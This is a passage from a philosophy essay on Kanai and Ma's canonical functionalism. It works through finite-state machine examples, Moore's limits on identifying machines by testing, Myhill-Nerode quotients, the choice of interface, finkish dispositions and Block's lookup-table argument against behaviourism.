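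The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the bound for a machine with r distinguishable states as an experiment of length r − 1, and notes that no smaller number is enough in general. The two bounds agree if length means the number of displays. The parity device and others like it show a word before the first input, so a test of r − 2 inputs gives r − 1 displays.

To identify an unknown profile, a tester must rule out every rival. Suppose she knows that the device has at most n states. Any two such machines have at most 2n states between them, so if their profiles differ, they differ after some history of at most 2n − 2 inputs. If she records the output after every history up to that length, only one profile will fit. This assumes that the device is deterministic, that she can reset it, and that she knows all its possible inputs.

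With a limit of two states, she needs to try the seven histories of up to two inputs. The number of histories rises to 31 with a limit of three states, 524,287 with ten and about 550 billion with 20. Choosing tests carefully can often reduce the work, but a finite limit may still be too large to be of much practical use for anything as complicated as an animal.

By the same reasoning, the results from the 15 histories prove that the device has the parity profile if the tester knows that it has at most three states. Such a device and the two-state parity device have at most five states between them, so any difference in their profiles must appear within three inputs. If the device might have four states, the results do not prove that it has the parity profile, because the sticking device also fits them.

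### When nobody knows the limit

The tester cannot work out the limit from the sample itself. However long the longest history in the sample, someone could build a sticking device that jams only on a later 1. The device would need more states to keep count, but it would give exactly the results the tester recorded.

Moore proved in general that, for any machine and any multiple experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results in that experiment but different results in another. He concluded that no experiment could identify "a completely unknown machine" from among all the possible ones. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains that the transitions an experimenter infers from her observations may be the complete table of a small machine or only part of the table of a larger one. Observation can therefore set a lower limit on the number of states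 a machine has, but not an upper limit.

The sticking device illustrates this. Once the tester has seen "odd" after 1111, as well as the 15 earlier results, she knows that the device has at least four states, because a device with three or fewer that gave those 15 results would be equivalent to the parity device. She still doesn't know whether it has more than four.

In a similar puzzle from MIT OpenCourseWare course material, students experiment for an hour on a machine with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a light. Pressing 0 turns the light off if it was on, pressing 1 turns it on if it was off, and nothing else seems to happen. The obvious diagram has two states, but a machine that did something new after a long combination of presses that nobody tried would have behaved the same way during that hour.

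According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, no algorithm can identify every machine whose number of states is unknown, although a large proportion of such machines can be identified. The result concerns machines that attach their outputs to transitions instead of states. This is consistent with Moore, because a procedure may give the right answer for most machines even though a finite record cannot guarantee that a given machine isn't one of the exceptions.

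Fields also concludes from Moore's theorem that no finite series of recorded results can prove that the same system produced them all. An observer with only a Geiger counter might get the same reading from a cobalt source one metre away as from a stronger caesium source two metres away, and somebody could swap the two without changing her records. Experiments that use resets or copies therefore need the further assumption that their trials tested the same device, or devices that were exactly alike.

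Fields stresses that scientists may still build models from what they have observed and use them to design further tests, provided they treat a model's completeness as a hypothesis. Kanai and Ma accept that complete equivalence is an idealisation and that real applications will need approximate versions, including some with a finite horizon. A version with a horizon of three inputs would treat Even and C0 as the same state.

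Kanai and Ma also write that an AI system's verbal reports, task performance and apparent self-descriptions do not by themselves make it conscious, and that what matters is its counterfactual organisation. Reports and test results are always a finite sample, which systems with very different profiles could have produced. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, argue that the overall dispositional profile would matter more than any single verbal output even if consciousness depended only on behaviour.

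### Evidence for a state and what the state is

The limits of testing bear directly only on how we find out which mental state a system is in. What it is for the system to be in that state is a separate question, so a definition of mental states can still refer to something that nobody could ever fully observe, even if that seems odd.

Suppose a parity device and a sticking device have each gone through the 15 trials with identical results. If being in a state consisted in having produced those results, the two devices would be in the same state after a reset. Then somebody enters 1111 into each, and the displays differ. The devices were already different before this test, because one had a catch that would jam on the third 1 and the other did not. The 15 trials hadn't revealed the catch, but it would be absurd to say that entering 1111 made the devices different.

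The crude operationalist makes a similar mistake about intelligence by defining it as passing a test that is only supposed to detect it. A theory that defines states by the complete profile allows that we can be wrong about them, because an observed sample of behaviour can suggest the wrong profile.

Inspecting a device's insides can also provide evidence. Someone could open the sticking device and see the catch, or find that the parity device contains a single switch with two positions and conclude that it has just two states. Given that limit, seven test results would be enough to establish what the parity device would do after any history of inputs. The results would still be evidence for the profile, which the device would have had even if nobody had tested it.

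A dispositional behaviourist can accept all of this. In Ryle's example, the spectators treat the drunkard's winning chess move as only weak evidence of skill. The behaviourist can also adopt B as her account of what it is for the parity device to start in Even, since B is just the endless list of displays she would have offered as her account anyway.

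## How states and transitions are derived from the complete profile

Functionalists care about internal states, but a complete profile lists only outputs. In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma show how to recover a set of states, and the transitions between them, from the profile. They call the result the system's canonical functional structure. Canonical functionalism is their name for the view that consciousness, if it is functional at all, depends on properties of this structure.

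Kanai and Ma use the example of a lift controller. Suppose a lift is standing at floor 3 with its doors open and a request waiting from floor 7. On their view, this state is defined by what could happen next. The close-door button may shut the doors, the alarm would start emergency mode, and the next journey may be upwards. Two controllers might store the request in different memory registers, but if no possible interaction would lead to different outputs, the two arrangements count as the same functional state. They describe a state as "a disposition toward a structured family of possible futures", which is close to Ryle's vocabulary.

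### From a machine to its canonical structure

The construction starts with a machine of the kind the parity device illustrates, in which the output depends only on the current state:

S = (X, x₀, δ, o)

X is the set of internal states, and the machine starts in x₀. As before, δ gives the next state for each state and input, δ\* extends δ to whole histories, and o gives the output in each state.

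The first step is to give every state a profile of its own. The future behaviour of a state x is the function

b_x(w) = o(δ\*(x, w))

b_x(w) is what the machine would display if it were in state x and then received the inputs in w. For the starting state, the function b_x is the machine's complete profile B.

Next, Kanai and Ma compare the states. Two states are equivalent if they have the same future behaviour:

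x ~ y if and only if b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every w in I\*

Two states are not equivalent if even one history leads to different displays from them, however long that history is and however unlikely anyone is to try it. For example, Even and C0, the starting states of the parity device and the sticking device, are not equivalent because their displays differ after 1111. When the number of states is finite, the method of splitting groups that separated these two states finds all the equivalent states.

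Kanai and Ma also discard any state that the machine could never enter from x₀. If a sticking device starts in C2, no input will ever take it to C0 or C1, so removing those states would leave its profile unchanged. The reachable states, R, are those of the form δ\*(x₀, u) for some history u.

Finally, they merge the reachable states that are equivalent. If [x] stands for the class of all reachable states equivalent to x, the canonical structure is the set of these classes, which mathematicians call a quotient:

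Can(S) = R / ~

The classes inherit outputs and transitions from their members:

ō([x]) = o(x)

δ̄([x], i) = [δ(x, i)]

To apply the second rule, we pick any member of the class, look up its next state, and take the class containing that state. This works only if the result is the same for every member, and many ways of merging states don't meet that condition. For example, C1 and C3 in the sticking device both display "odd". If we merged them for that reason, the merged state would have no definite successor under input 1, because C1 leads to C2 while C3 leads back to itself.

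Equivalent states cannot cause this problem. Suppose x ~ y, and let x′ and y′ be the states that follow them after some input i. Applying w in x′ has the same result as applying i and then w in x, and likewise for y. So for every w:

b_x′(w) = b_x(iw) = b_y(iw) = b_y′(w)

The two next states therefore have the same future behaviour and belong to the same class. Equivalent states also have the same output, since they give the same display after the empty history. An equivalence relation that transitions preserve in this way is a congruence, and it makes the quotient a working machine instead of just a list of groups.

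### Four states reduced to two

Kanai and Ma apply the construction to a parity machine with four states.

| State | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | "even" |
| b | a | d | "even" |
| c | d | a | "odd" |
| d | c | b | "odd" |

They don't specify a starting state, but it makes no difference here, because the machine can get from any state to any other.

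Grouping the states by display gives {a, b} and {c, d}. A 0 takes each state to the other member of its own group, and a 1 takes each state to a member of the other group. No further input can split either group, so a ~ b and c ~ d. But a and c are not equivalent, since they already have different displays. If E is the class {a, b} and O is the class {c, d}, the canonical structure is:

| Canonical state | Display | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
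|---|---|---|---|
| E | "even" | E | O |
| O | "odd" | O | E |

This is the table of the original parity device with its two states renamed.

Kanai and Ma describe the difference between a and b as a distinction at the level of implementation that never affects future outputs, but it is still a real difference. If the machine starts in a, it is in a or c after an even number of 0s and in b or d after an odd number. Its state thus carries a record of the 1s and a record of the 0s, but its outputs depend only on the record of the 1s. The quotient removes the record of the 0s. It also removes some changes of state, because the four-state machine moves from a to b when it receives a 0, whereas its canonical structure stays in E.

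The Ramsey-style definitions of functional states already allowed this kind of grouping. They require a machine to have some property P suitably related to another property Q, and "being in a or b" can serve as P. The four-state machine therefore fits both a two-state table and a four-state table. A functionalist who relies on machine tables needs a way to choose between them, and Kanai and Ma choose the smallest table that preserves every future output.

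### Building a machine from outputs alone

So far the construction has started with a machine whose internal states we know. Kanai and Ma also build a machine from a profile B alone.

Suppose that a history u has already occurred. The part of the profile that still lies ahead is the residual behaviour B_u:

B_u(v) = B(uv)

Here uv means the inputs in u followed by those in v. The next table shows part of the parity device's residual behaviour after five histories.

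| History already applied | No further input | Then 0 | Then 1 | Then 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | "even" | "even" | "odd" | "even" |
| 0 | "even" | "even" | "odd" | "even" |
| 1 | "odd" | "odd" | "even" | "odd" |
| 10 | "odd" | "odd" | "even" | "odd" |
| 11 | "even" | "even" | "odd" | "even" |

There are only two different rows. Adding more columns or histories would not produce a third, because each row depends only on whether its history contains an even or odd number of 1s. The infinitely many histories therefore leave two residual behaviours, B_ε and B_1.

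Kanai and Ma use the residual behaviours as the states of a new machine, M_B. It starts in B_ε, which is the whole profile B. When it receives an input i in state B_u, it moves to B_ui. Its output in B_u is B_u(ε), which equals B(u). For the parity device, this gives a two-state machine that stays in the same state after a 0 and changes state after a 1.

The same method gives four states each for the sticking device and the trace player, which replays the displays from one run. The player's states form a line that ends in a loop, and from each state both inputs lead to the same next state. The player does less than the parity device but has more canonical states, so the number of states is a poor guide to a system's sophistication.

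Some profiles need infinitely many states. Consider a counter that displays "yes" when it has received more 1s than 0s. After a hundred 1s, it would take a hundred 0s to change the display, and after a hundred and one 1s, it would take a hundred and one. Each extra 1 leaves a new residual behaviour, so no finite machine has this profile, but the definitions still apply to it.

### The theorem and its proof

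The theorem says that if two deterministic machines S and T have the same inputs, the same outputs and the same complete profile, their canonical structures are isomorphic:

If B_S = B_T, then Can(S) ≅ Can(T).

Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair their states one to one so that paired states have the same output and each input takes paired states to paired states. Isomorphic structures differ only in what we call their states. By the theorem, both canonical structures are isomorphic to M_B.

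The first step in the proof is to show that M_B has the profile B. After any history u, the machine is in state B_u and outputs B(u), as the profile requires.

Now take any machine S with that profile, and let x be the state that S reaches after the history u. If S then receives the inputs in v, its output must be B(uv), because S has received uv in total. But B(uv) is also B_u(v). Therefore:

b_x(v) = B_u(v) for every v

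The future behaviour of a reachable state is the residual behaviour of any history that leads to it, so all histories that lead to the same state must leave the same residual behaviour.

We can therefore match each reachable state x with the residual behaviour B_u of a history u that leads to it. The match preserves outputs, since o(x) = B(u) = B_u(ε). It also preserves transitions, because an input i takes S from x to the state it reaches after ui, and takes M_B from B_u to B_ui. Two reachable states match the same residual behaviour exactly when they have the same future behaviour, which is when ~ merges them. So each merged class matches a different residual behaviour, and every residual behaviour has a matching class. Can(S) is therefore isomorphic to M_B. Since T has the same profile, the same argument shows that Can(T) is isomorphic to M_B, and therefore to Can(S).

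So M_B is as small as a machine with profile B can be. Every such machine has at least one reachable state for each residual behaviour, and usually more.

Conversely, we can recover B from the canonical structure and its starting state by calculating the output after every history. The structure and the profile therefore contain the same information. Kanai and Ma correctly write that the structure is "richer than actual input-output behavior", since no run or sample contains the whole profile. But the structure is no richer than the profile, and critics can use this to argue that behaviourism has returned.

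### Where the mathematics comes from

Kanai and Ma credit the construction to classical work on minimal realisation (the search for the smallest machine that produces a given input-output behaviour) and Myhill-Nerode equivalence. They regard only their use of it in the theory of consciousness as new.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode's 1957 theorem is about sets of strings, such as the set of all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. Two strings are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always leaves them either both in the set or both outside it. By the theorem, a finite machine can recognise the set if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings, and the number of classes is the number of states in the smallest deterministic machine that recognises it. If we read "even" as "in the set" and "odd" as "not in the set", two strings are equivalent exactly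 when they leave the parity device with the same residual behaviour. Kanai and Ma's version differs mainly in allowing more than two outputs and infinitely many states.

Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that looks for structure in random processes, uses a similar, more recent construction. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) take a process that produces an endless sequence of symbols and group two pasts together if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. Each group is a "causal state", and the causal states and their transition probabilities make up the process's epsilon-machine. The current causal state and the next symbol together fix the next causal state, for much the same reason that the quotient has well-defined transitions. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other grouping predicts as well while storing less information about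 the past. They also note the analogy with Nerode's classes.

Kanai and Ma list three differences between the causal states of computational mechanics and the states in their canonical structures. Epsilon-machines mainly predict random processes, whereas canonical structures describe systems that respond to inputs. Computational mechanics usually works from observed histories, whereas Kanai and Ma start with a system and merge its internal states. They also intend the canonical structure to be what a theory of consciousness is about.

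The parity device shows why the first difference matters. Suppose an observer sees only its display. If the inputs are all 0s, the display never changes, and the process has one causal state. If they are all 1s, the display alternates, and the process has two. If a fair coin decides each input, past displays don't help predict the next one, so there is again one causal state. The device is the same in all three cases, but the epsilon-machine of its display depends on which inputs actually arrive.

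Computational mechanics has a remedy for this. In *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) define causal states for systems with inputs. They group pasts, which include both inputs and outputs, by the probabilities they give to future outputs *conditional on* future inputs. This definition gives the parity device two states whatever its inputs are. The inputs affect how often a system visits each state, but not what the states are. In one of their examples, a system with two causal states stays in one state while every input is 1, so its stored information is zero bits. When the inputs are coin tosses, it spends equal time in both states and stores one bit.

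Barnett and Crutchfield also allow random outputs. They describe a system that copies its input if it has received an even number of 1s since the last 0, and otherwise outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The system's record of whether that number is even or odd affects only the probabilities of its outputs. The same idea could extend canonical functionalism to probabilistic automata like Putnam's.

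Kanai and Ma's second difference is also smaller than it looks, because M_B groups histories by their futures without reference to any internal state. The two accounts differ more sharply over events that never happen. Shalizi and Crutchfield's causal states are unique only up to a set of histories with probability zero, on the grounds that nobody ever observes them. Kanai and Ma make no such exception, so two states count as different even if they would differ only after a history that will certainly never occur.

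The word "causal" also has a weaker meaning here than usual. Shalizi and Crutchfield explain that their theory uses causation only in Hume's sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another, and they replace even this with a probabilistic version. Kanai and Ma's transitions also describe what would follow if an input were different, but the calculation that produces them does not identify which parts of the system cause the change.

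### What "transition-sensitive" means

Kanai and Ma describe the object of their theory as a "complete counterfactual profile of possible state transitions and outputs" when they distinguish their view from behaviourism. Their formal definition is narrower, because the function b_x assigns an output to each history but does not record which states the machine passes through. The test for equivalence compares only outputs, and the transitions of the canonical structure result from the merging that follows.

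Adding the states themselves to the profile, to bring the definition into line with the prose, would leave no two states equivalent, because each state's profile would begin with that state. The four-state machine would then keep all its states, contrary to Kanai and Ma's own example.

Recording only the canonical state at each step would avoid this result but add nothing. If two states have the same future outputs, every history takes them to states that also have the same future outputs, so their sequences of canonical states are already the same.

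A third option is to compare whole patterns of transitions while ignoring the names of the states. Many readers might expect this from a theory of internal organisation. This comparison would distinguish the four-state machine from the two-state parity device, because a 0 changes the state of the first but not of the second. Canonical functionalism treats the two machines as functionally the same, so this cannot be its criterion either.

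The theory is "transition-sensitive" in that it can distinguish states with the same present output, such as C1 and C3 in the sticking device, which both display "odd". It also yields a machine with its own transitions, which determine how each input changes what the system would do later. The theory is not sensitive to internal changes that could never show up in an output. In their follow-up paper, Kanai and Ma accept that the original construction is "analogous to a behavioral criterion", and they add internal interventions and readings to capture such changes.

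### The claim about consciousness

The theorem itself has no implications for consciousness, since it is as true of lifts as of people. Kanai and Ma connect the two with their premise that states with the same future outputs are alike in whatever functional properties bear on consciousness. To put it formally, let C(S, x) be the consciousness-relevant property that system S has in state x. Then:

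If state x of S and state y of T have the same future behaviour, then C(S, x) = C(T, y).

They also express it by saying that C factors through the quotient:

C(S, x) = Ĉ([x])

So knowing a state's class is enough to work out the property. In this respect, a and b must be the same as each other and as Even in the two-state device. Nobody supposes that being the four-state machine feels like anything, but if it did, a long series of 0s would move the machine back and forth between a and b without changing the feeling.

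The premise allows E and O to differ but does not require them to. It rules out theories on which consciousness depends on something that can vary within a class, such as what the system is made of or a memory that could never affect an output.

The phrase "consciousness-relevant functional property" can make the premise seem less controversial than it is. If a functional property is by definition one that equivalent states share, the premise is trivially true, and a critic can accept it while denying that consciousness is a functional property. The premise becomes a substantial claim when C includes experience itself, as Kanai and Ma intend.

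*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the corresponding claim in Kanai's wider theory. It argues that two systems could share the same causal and dynamical organisation and still differ in consciousness, because only one of them sustains itself through metabolism. The theorem does not help against this objection, which concerns the premise.

Kanai and Ma also present their claim as a sharper version of David Chalmers's principle that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. But the canonical structure is the coarsest one that still determines every output. If fine-grained organisation includes internal differences that never affect the output, the premise therefore requires more systems to be alike in consciousness than Chalmers's principle does.

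Which systems these are depends on what counts as an input and an output. If the four-state machine had a second display for the number of 0s, a and b would no longer be equivalent, and its canonical structure would have four states.

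## Which future interactions count

Kanai and Ma merge two states when no "admissible" future interaction would distinguish them. An interaction is admissible only if it falls within an interface, the set of inputs and outputs that the theorist has chosen to count. An interaction outside the interface cannot separate two states, however much it would change what the system does. Kanai and Ma accept that different choices of inputs, outputs, interventions, time scale and environment may give different canonical structures.

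### One lamp, several structures

A mains lamp might have a non-rechargeable spare battery that can keep it on through one brief power cut. If the battery is empty, a cut turns the lamp off, and it stays off until someone presses the switch.

| State | Light | Next state after a press | Next state after a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-full | lit | Off-full | On-empty |
| On-empty | lit | Off-empty | Off-empty |
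| Off-full | dark | On-full | Off-full |
| Off-empty | dark | On-empty | Off-empty |

If a press is the only input and the light is the only output, On-full and On-empty are equivalent, because from either state repeated presses turn the light off, then on, and so on. Off-full and Off-empty are equivalent for the same reason.

Adding a power cut as an input distinguishes the two states in each pair. After a cut, the lamp stays lit if it was in On-full and goes dark if it was in On-empty. A press followed by a cut distinguishes Off-full from Off-empty in the same way. Adding an output can also distinguish them: if the lamp has a battery gauge and its reading counts as an output, all four states have different outputs before anyone presses the switch.

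Removing an input can make two states equivalent. If cuts count as inputs but presses do not, Off-full and Off-empty are equivalent because no input can turn the lamp on.

| Inputs | Outputs | Groups of equivalent states |
|---|---|---|
| press | light | {On-full, On-empty}, {Off-full, Off-empty} |
| press, cut | light | {On-full}, {On-empty}, {Off-full}, {Off-empty} |
| cut | light | {On-full}, {On-empty}, {Off-full, Off-empty} |
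| press | light, gauge | {On-full}, {On-empty}, {Off-full}, {Off-empty} |

(The table compares all four states, whether or not the lamp could reach them from a particular starting state.)

The lamp is the same in every row. A larger interface can split states but never merge them, because any history that separated two states before is still available.

If nothing counted as an output, all states would merge, and Kanai and Ma's premise would imply that every state of every system is alike in consciousness. If every physical measurement counted, hardly any states would merge. A chemical test would distinguish neurons from silicon, so the premise couldn't support the functionalist's claim that systems made of either might have the same pain. Functionalists therefore can't avoid choosing an interface by counting every measurement as an output.

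An interface that is too small can lead to false claims about experience. One that is too large only means that the theory implies little about experience, because the premise allows states that differ functionally to be alike in consciousness.

### Patients, drugs and short lives

Suppose two patients receive a paralysing drug before an operation, but only one also receives an anaesthetic. The other is awake and in agony. While the drugs last, neither moves, whatever anyone says or does to them. If the interface contains only sounds, touches and movements during that period, the patients are in equivalent states, and the premise implies that they are alike in consciousness.

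A functionalist has to add something to the interface. One option is to include what the patients would do later, since the one who was awake might report what she had heard. But this won't help if that patient has also received a drug that will erase her memory of the operation. An antidote to the paralysing drug would still separate the two, because only the awake patient would cry out if given it now. If no antidote could work, the functionalist would need readings from inside the body.

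Once an antidote counts as an input, it is hard to exclude other drugs. Two people looking at the same view might differ only in how quickly their livers break down a certain sedative. A dose would make one sleep longer, so if the sedative counts, they are in different functional states. The view may still look the same to them, but the premise no longer guarantees this. The functionalist would like to include the antidote and exclude the sedative. The obvious reason, that the antidote reveals an experience the patient is already having, relies on knowing which patient is having one.

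Inputs that destroy a system cause less trouble than inputs that rewire it. If a hammer blow leaves a parity device permanently blank whichever state it was in, the blow gives no reason to count those states as different. But suppose one parity device has a screwed case and another has a glued case, and a technician can open only the screwed one and would convert it into a sticking device. If the technician's visit is an admissible input, the two devices are in different functional states, although they compute parity in the same way.

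A theorist might also want to leave out stimuli that the organism would never meet. Suppose two cave fish would respond differently only to a radio frequency that no natural source produces. If the interface contains only what their surroundings can supply, they are in equivalent states. If somebody then builds a transmitter near the cave, their states are no longer equivalent, although neither fish has changed. Kanai and Ma allow functional states to depend on the environment. When they call these states "intrinsic", they mean that the states do not depend on an observer's interpretation. But it would be odd if building a transmitter removed the guarantee that the two fish feel the same.

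If systems have a limited lifetime, counting only the input histories they can survive may group states in a way that leaves the next group undetermined. With a limit of three inputs, for example, Even and C0, the starting states of the parity device and the sticking device, fall into the same group. But an input of 1 takes Even to Odd and C0 to C1, which belong to different groups because they differ within three inputs. Kanai and Ma's follow-up paper rules out such groupings by requiring that the current group, the input and any intervention together determine the next group.

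A better profile includes wear, so that a worn-out device can still receive inputs but displays nothing. However, an old device and a new one would then differ in how many more inputs they could survive. By the same reasoning, two people of different ages would hardly ever be in exactly the same functional state, even if their headaches felt the same.

### When the test changes the disposition

Dispositional behaviourists have a similar problem, because they have to specify the circumstances in which a disposition would show itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Ryle among those who explicitly endorsed the simple conditional analysis, on which something is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way when it received the stimulus.

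C. B. Martin, who had discussed dispositions with Ryle, published the best-known counterexample in 1994. In his example, a wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a dead wire attached to an "electro-fink", a machine that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. If a conductor touched this wire, current would flow, but the wire is dead until then. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it, so that current would not flow even though the wire is live until then. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the wire to be live.

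Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. He points out that the reversed machine could be as ordinary as a fast circuit-breaker. He also imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and, if anyone struck it, would cast a spell to stop it being fragile. The glass would not break if struck, but it is an exact duplicate of fragile glasses from the same production line. Lewis concludes that it is fragile too, because he thinks a thing's dispositions depend only on its intrinsic properties and the laws of nature.

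His repaired analysis therefore refers to an intrinsic property B that underlies the disposition. Something is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if it has some such B and, if it received s and kept B for long enough, s and its having B would together cause r. B must also be everything the thing itself contributes to the cause, so the response cannot depend on a further property that the thing would gain only during the test. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because it would break if struck while it kept its present structure. The dead wire does not count as live, since it has no suitable B before the conductor arrives.

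This does not deal with masks, which block the response without removing the disposition. A fragile glass packed in foam keeps its structure but does not break when struck. Lewis suggests that the disagreement may be only about how to describe the disposition. We can say that a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it and that an antidote masks this disposition, or that the poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it *without* the antidote. He prefers the second description, which makes the antidote's absence part of the stimulus.

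According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen extend this strategy to finks and defend the simple analysis. On their view, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but it is disposed to break when struck without packing. According to the same encyclopaedia, this conflicts with the idea that dispositions are intrinsic, because an exact duplicate of the glass that is unpacked is disposed to break when struck.

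### Does a profile avoid the problem?

A complete profile records outputs however they come about and is not an analysis of what it is to be live or fragile, so finks and masks are not counterexamples to it.

But the entries depend on how the theorist describes the inputs. If an input is "a conductor touches the wire, with the surroundings as they are", the profile of Martin's dead wire includes a flow of current. If the input is "a conductor touches the wire and nothing else acts on it", no current flows, and the machine's action counts as a separate input. The packed glass's profile likewise depends on whether the input is a blow to the box or a force on the glass. A theorist who describes inputs at the surface of the wire or glass gets the ordinary answers without Lewis's repair, but she does so by choosing an interface, much as Choi and Gundersen choose a stimulus.

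This method does not work if the fink is inside the system. Suppose a woman feels nothing, but an implant would put her in pain as soon as anything affected her. Call this state N, and let P be the state in which she is already in pain but won't show it until something affects her. N and P have the same present output, and each input takes both to the same next state, so they have the same future behaviour. Canonical functionalism therefore has to treat N and P as the same state, although she is in pain only in P.

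One could reply that her implant is part of her, so she does have the disposition to cry out. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield adapts Choi's suggestion that nothing inside a thing can be a fink for its dispositions. He adds that dispositions with no localised causal basis may be immune to finks altogether, in which case a conditional analysis might work for them. That would help anyone who wants to describe a whole system's dispositions by a profile. But the woman would still not be in pain before anything affected her, and a behaviourist who identifies pain with the disposition would have to say that she was in pain.

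If the implant responds to every input, testing more inputs cannot distinguish N from P. Measuring a new output could, such as a brain reading that differs between the two states before any input arrives. Lewis's requirement that the thing keep B also refers to something internal, which a profile of outward responses does not include. Kanai and Ma later include "clamping operations", which hold an internal variable fixed, among the interventions a theory may admit. The woman with the implant is therefore another reason to look inside the system, but the functionalist still has to decide which internal readings and interventions count.

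### Who chooses the interface

Kanai and Ma reply that a theorist may choose an interface, but "she does not freely assign the resulting equivalence classes". This is true of the lamp. Once we decide that presses count and power cuts don't, the way the lamp works makes On-full and On-empty equivalent, and relabelling the states can't make On-full equivalent to Off-full.

The choice of interface still determines whether On-full and On-empty count as one state. This is harmless for a lamp, since a householder and an electrician can use different descriptions for different purposes. But whether a patient is in pain cannot depend on anyone's purposes. If consciousness is a property of canonical structures, there must be a correct interface for it, and a theorist's choice is a hypothesis that may be wrong. Kanai and Ma seem to accept this, since they leave a theory of consciousness to specify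 which interactions matter.

That theory needs an independent justification for its choice of interface. If it defined the correct interface as one that separates any two states that differ in experience, the premise that equivalent states are alike in consciousness would be true by definition, even if consciousness depended on the chemistry of neurons.

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, address the charge of observer-relativity by separating three tiers of choice. The first is the choice of labels. An observer can read the same sequence of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock-market prices, and nothing in the circuit makes one reading more correct than the other. They concede that consciousness cannot depend on anything in this tier.

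The second tier consists of the system's boundary, the variables that describe the system, and the interventions that count. The theorist has to choose these, but evidence constrains the choice. The third tier is the grain, or level of detail, at which to describe the system's organisation. Ma and Kanai argue that the system's own dynamics determine the grain once the theorist has made the second-tier choices and adopted a criterion for selecting a grain. They give canonical structures as one example of what the dynamics determine in this way.

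Alexander Lerchner, a critic of computational theories of consciousness, holds that calling a physical state a "readout" or "hidden state" already labels it. One might similarly object that choosing a set of interventions is just choosing an alphabet of labels. Ma and Kanai answer that a choice of interventions, unlike a labelling, can be empirically wrong, because it may predict effects that do not occur. For example, theories of consciousness disagree about whether the relevant structure is in the back of the brain or the prefrontal cortex, and experiments that alter brain activity can test their predictions.

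This is a good reason not to treat an interface as a mere label, but it is less clear that we can choose one by experiment. A single power cut would disprove the claim that On-full and On-empty respond alike to power cuts. But someone who leaves power cuts out of the interface has made no claim about them. Every row of the lamp's interface table is correct, so no experiment on the lamp could show which row to use.

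Scientists studying consciousness have more evidence, since patients who recover can often report whether they were awake. But two theories might use interfaces that agree wherever reports are available and disagree about a patient who will never recover. Ma and Kanai grant that data do not uniquely determine the second-tier choices, and they do not claim that the system itself selects them. They also accept that the choice of criterion for grain depends on what one takes consciousness to be.

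Kanai and Ma sound more confident in the follow-up paper, where they write that their structure is not "a theory-relative construction", because admissible interventions and readings are those that belong to the system's physical organisation and normal operation. This rules out the arbitrary mappings that Putnam used against functionalism. But the lamp's switch, mains supply and battery all belong to its physical organisation, so the requirement does not settle which of them to include. Including everything that belongs to the physical organisation may make the interface so large that neurons and silicon can never be in equivalent states.

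This view can avoid making consciousness relative to an observer's choice only if something other than the canonical construction makes one interface correct. A dispositional behaviourist must similarly justify the circumstances and responses on her list. If both theorists choose what a person can perceive, say and do, their profiles will be identical.

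## Lookup tables and the charge of behaviourism

Suppose a canonical functionalist and a dispositional behaviourist agree on an interface, and two systems have the same complete profile over it. One system works out its responses, while the other looks them up in an enormous store. Block uses the name "psychologism" for the doctrine that two systems could be alike in everything they do, are disposed to do, are able to do and would have done given different stimuli, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently.

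Some philosophers who are not behaviourists also reject this doctrine. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who wrote in 1976 that if a Martian or a robot used language as we do, we could credit it with an implicit knowledge of meaning as rightly as we credit a human speaker, "even though their internal mechanisms were entirely different".

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block's target is the behaviourist view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can define "sensible" without circularity. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, in his opinion, no intelligence. (Philosophers often call it "Blockhead". Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made a similar point about lookup tables in 1956.)

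English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a very large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which everything one party types is sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers answer as a particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They then record the list on tape. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this process until the hour is up.

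In another version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree. They write one reply to each possible opening remark, one reply to each thing the judge might type next, and so on. The machine only has to keep its place in the tree. Because it makes no random choices, it is the version to compare with Kanai and Ma's deterministic machines.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it there. But the machine would be no more intelligent if its tapes had arisen by cosmic accident. He explains that it is unintelligent because its information processing is of the most elementary sort.

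He admits a gap in the argument. Psychologism is about two systems with exactly the same actual and possible behaviour, but he has only described a machine that replies sensibly, not one that duplicates a real person. To close the gap, he suggests that the programmers could use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. We can call the result the Bertha tree. Its replies would all match hers.

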